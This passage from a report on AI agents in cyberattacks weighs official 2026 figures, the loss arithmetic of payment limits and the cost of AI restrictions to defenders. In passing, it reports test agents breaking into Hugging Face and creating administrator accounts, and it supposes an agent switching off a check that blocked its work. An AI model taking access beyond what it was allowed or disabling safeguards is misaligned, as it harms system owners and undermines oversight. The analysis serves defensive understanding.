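times as many targets as before. That is 5 times as many at 80 per cent and 10 times at 90 per cent. A further rise to 95 per cent would double the number again, to 20. This assumes that the attacker can afford enough agents and that the remaining human work does not get harder, so it is an upper estimate.

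### What officials reported in late 2026

A year later, officials were describing many groups of attackers. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) released figures for April to mid-October in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). The NCSC then published its warning on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The FBI's notice, which followed on 5 December, calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

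| Source | What it reports | Does it tie this to agents? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | "A marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, across several sectors | Yes, and it names the agent software involved | The number of incidents |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September | No, it gives only the numbers | The causes of the breaches |
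| FBI | Campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement | Yes, directly | Victims, a count, and a comparison with earlier months |

The NCSC's warning was a recent change of position. On 3 November, its officials were still saying that experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the flood of newly discovered software weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Either the situation changed quickly or the NCSC took several weeks to recognise a rise that had begun in September. Monthly figures would help settle this.

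In Japan, breach reports rose from 166 in April to 303 in September, or about 10 a day, and then to about 52 a day in early October. These figures are preliminary and leave out reports that go through other ministries, such as those from finance and telecoms firms. Companies also report breaches after they discover them, so some of October's reports may concern earlier attacks.

One attack can also produce many reports, because a company and the contractor that handles its data may both have to file one. If an attacker broke into a bookkeeping-software company with 300 business customers, the regulator could receive 301 reports. A December headline, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this duplication matters, so the number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports.

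The evidence that AI caused the Japanese surge is even weaker. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) states that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI, but doesn't say who thinks so. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office more cautiously considered it possible that attackers had used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, particularly since the NCSC dates the rise it reported to about the same time, but the 830 reports are not evidence of 830 attacks by agents.

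The FBI has stronger evidence because it relies on reports from victims and its own investigations. Skinner notes that CISA has also responded to what it calls "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Some security companies are turning away clients because they cannot keep up, although others disagree about the surge (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Agents have clearly taken part in some attacks, but no published figure gives their share of the total.

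### How accidents and misuse make each other worse

The simplest way weak controls help people who mean harm is by leaving too much access open. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A criminal's agent can use an exposed credential just as easily as a stray test agent can.

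A company that considers only accidents will therefore undervalue limits on access. If an agent has a chance *a* of a serious accident in a year and a chance *h* of a hijacking, and either could cost up to *L*, the expected loss is at most about

(a + h) × L

Suppose the furniture maker has $200,000 in the bank and puts the yearly chance of an accident at 2 per cent and of deliberate harm at 3 per cent. The expected loss is then up to $10,000 a year. A daily payment limit that caps the loss at $25,000 would reduce this to $1,250, a saving of $8,750. An owner who thought only about accidents would put the saving at $3,500 and might decide the limit was not worth the trouble. The percentages are invented, but anyone who counts only accidents will undervalue a control that also protects against deliberate harm.

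Accidents can also create openings for attackers. An agent that saves a password in a shared file, or switches off a check that was blocking its work, may do no damage itself, but a thief may later find the password. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts on an internal service. An outsider who got hold of one would have had access that no employee had meant to grant. The FBI warns that automated attacks quickly combine several minor configuration errors into control of a whole system, so small errors that a company tolerates become more dangerous together.

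Misuse also causes accidents. Someone who runs fifty agents against fifty companies cannot follow what each is doing, and an agent sent to copy a database could delete it by mistake. Johnson reports that the NCSC found effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers may not have intended some of those outages, though the NCSC does not say so.

#### Records and intent

Poor records make it hard to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose the invoice agent pays $8,000 to an unknown account. It may have misread a number, a forged email may have fooled it, or a dishonest employee may have told it to pay. The owner should respond differently in each case, by correcting the agent, looking for an intruder or calling the police. If the log records only the payment, the owner can't tell from it which of the three happened.

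To tell them apart, the owner needs a record of what the agent read before it paid, what instructions it received and who gave them. Even a full record may not explain why the model chose one action over another. The NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries warn that the range of tools and behaviours open to an agent makes its choices hard to explain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. But the owner can still see from the record whether a forged email arrived shortly before the payment.

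Uncertainty about intent helps wrongdoers in two ways. A dishonest employee can blame the agent, and the firm will struggle to disprove it. Staff who often see harmless odd behaviour also learn to dismiss warnings. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a test and let the test continue, presumably because odd behaviour seemed less alarming coming from a test. An attacker would benefit from the same assumption at any company whose own agents regularly access systems they should not.

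#### Why small firms become worth attacking

Cheap agents change which targets are worth an attacker's time. An attack is worth trying if

p × V > c

where p is its chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain and c is the cost of trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and yields $8,000, an attempt is worth $80 on average. A criminal would not spend $500 of skilled labour on that, but might well spend $5 on an agent. A furniture maker that was once too small to bother with is now a reasonable target.

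A $2,000 payment limit would cut the value of an attempt to $20, which would still leave a profit. If the firm also confirmed new bank details by phone, and only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, an attempt would be worth 20 cents. The limit alone reduces the damage, but adding the phone check might persuade the attacker to go elsewhere.

### The case that little has changed

The NCSC, which reported the rise, also provides the best evidence against alarm. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools added no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Its annual review contains a similar assessment. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

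Agents try so many things so quickly that defenders can easily notice their activity, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to notice. In the campaigns the FBI describes, people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, so police can look for a human suspect.

All of this supports treating agents as an ordinary security problem. In August, the NCSC recommended sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls for companies' own agents, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Several of these measures also limit intruders, so a company doesn't need separate programmes for accidents and crime.

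But preventable attacks can still become much more common. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 firms have left an old password exposed. An attacker who can examine 100 firms a year will find about 5 of the 500, while one whose agents can examine all 10,000 will find every one. The weakness is old, and each firm could have fixed it in an afternoon, but the firms have lost the protection of being hard to find, which many small firms had relied on without realising it. The NCSC makes the same point about forgotten keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which agents can now find in minutes.

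The claim that nothing is new may also soon be out of date. A week after its November warning, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026). Two models had just solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The November findings describe what attackers had already done, mostly with cheap or older models, while the December result shows what the strongest models can do in a test. If similar abilities reach open-weight models, good practice will have to include fixing flaws much faster. The NCSC already advises companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, which protects them even from flaws nobody has found yet.

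### What restrictions cost defenders

Restrictions on using AI for hacking also affect the people who defend against hackers. A security team has to look for weaknesses in its own systems, study malicious code and work out what an intruder did. A filter that checks only the request may not be able to distinguish this work from an attack.

Hugging Face's responders reportedly turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 while dealing with the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A company can run such a model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send stolen credentials or customers' data to another company, and no provider can refuse a request halfway through the investigation. The same features attract criminals, so a ban on open-weight models would take a useful tool from both defenders and criminals.

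A provider's blocks can hurt defenders more than attackers. A blocked attacker can spend a week finding another model, while a blocked responder may lose hours with the intruder still inside. The FBI recommends that companies set their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and review those actions afterwards, because agents move faster than people. It also recommends testing networks more often with automated tools. Artex was one such tool, so its removal from GitHub may have inconvenienced honest testers more than criminals who already had copies.

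Defenders also have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. In September, David Chismon, who helped write the NCSC's November warning, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that ideas for autonomous defence were not mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next one, but a defender whose agent wrongly shuts down the payment system has caused the outage they were trying to prevent. The guardrails that make a defender's agent safe to use also slow it down, and criminals have no reason to accept the same delay.

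Providers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer filters and closer monitoring. Verification would favour large companies, though, since a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may have no employer to vouch for them. It would also create valuable accounts for criminals to steal. Even so, a provider that knows its customer and keeps a record of the work can respond to abuse, which it cannot do once the customer has moved to an open-weight model. Companies should arrange this access before they need it, because a provider will find it hard to verify a stranger during a break-in.
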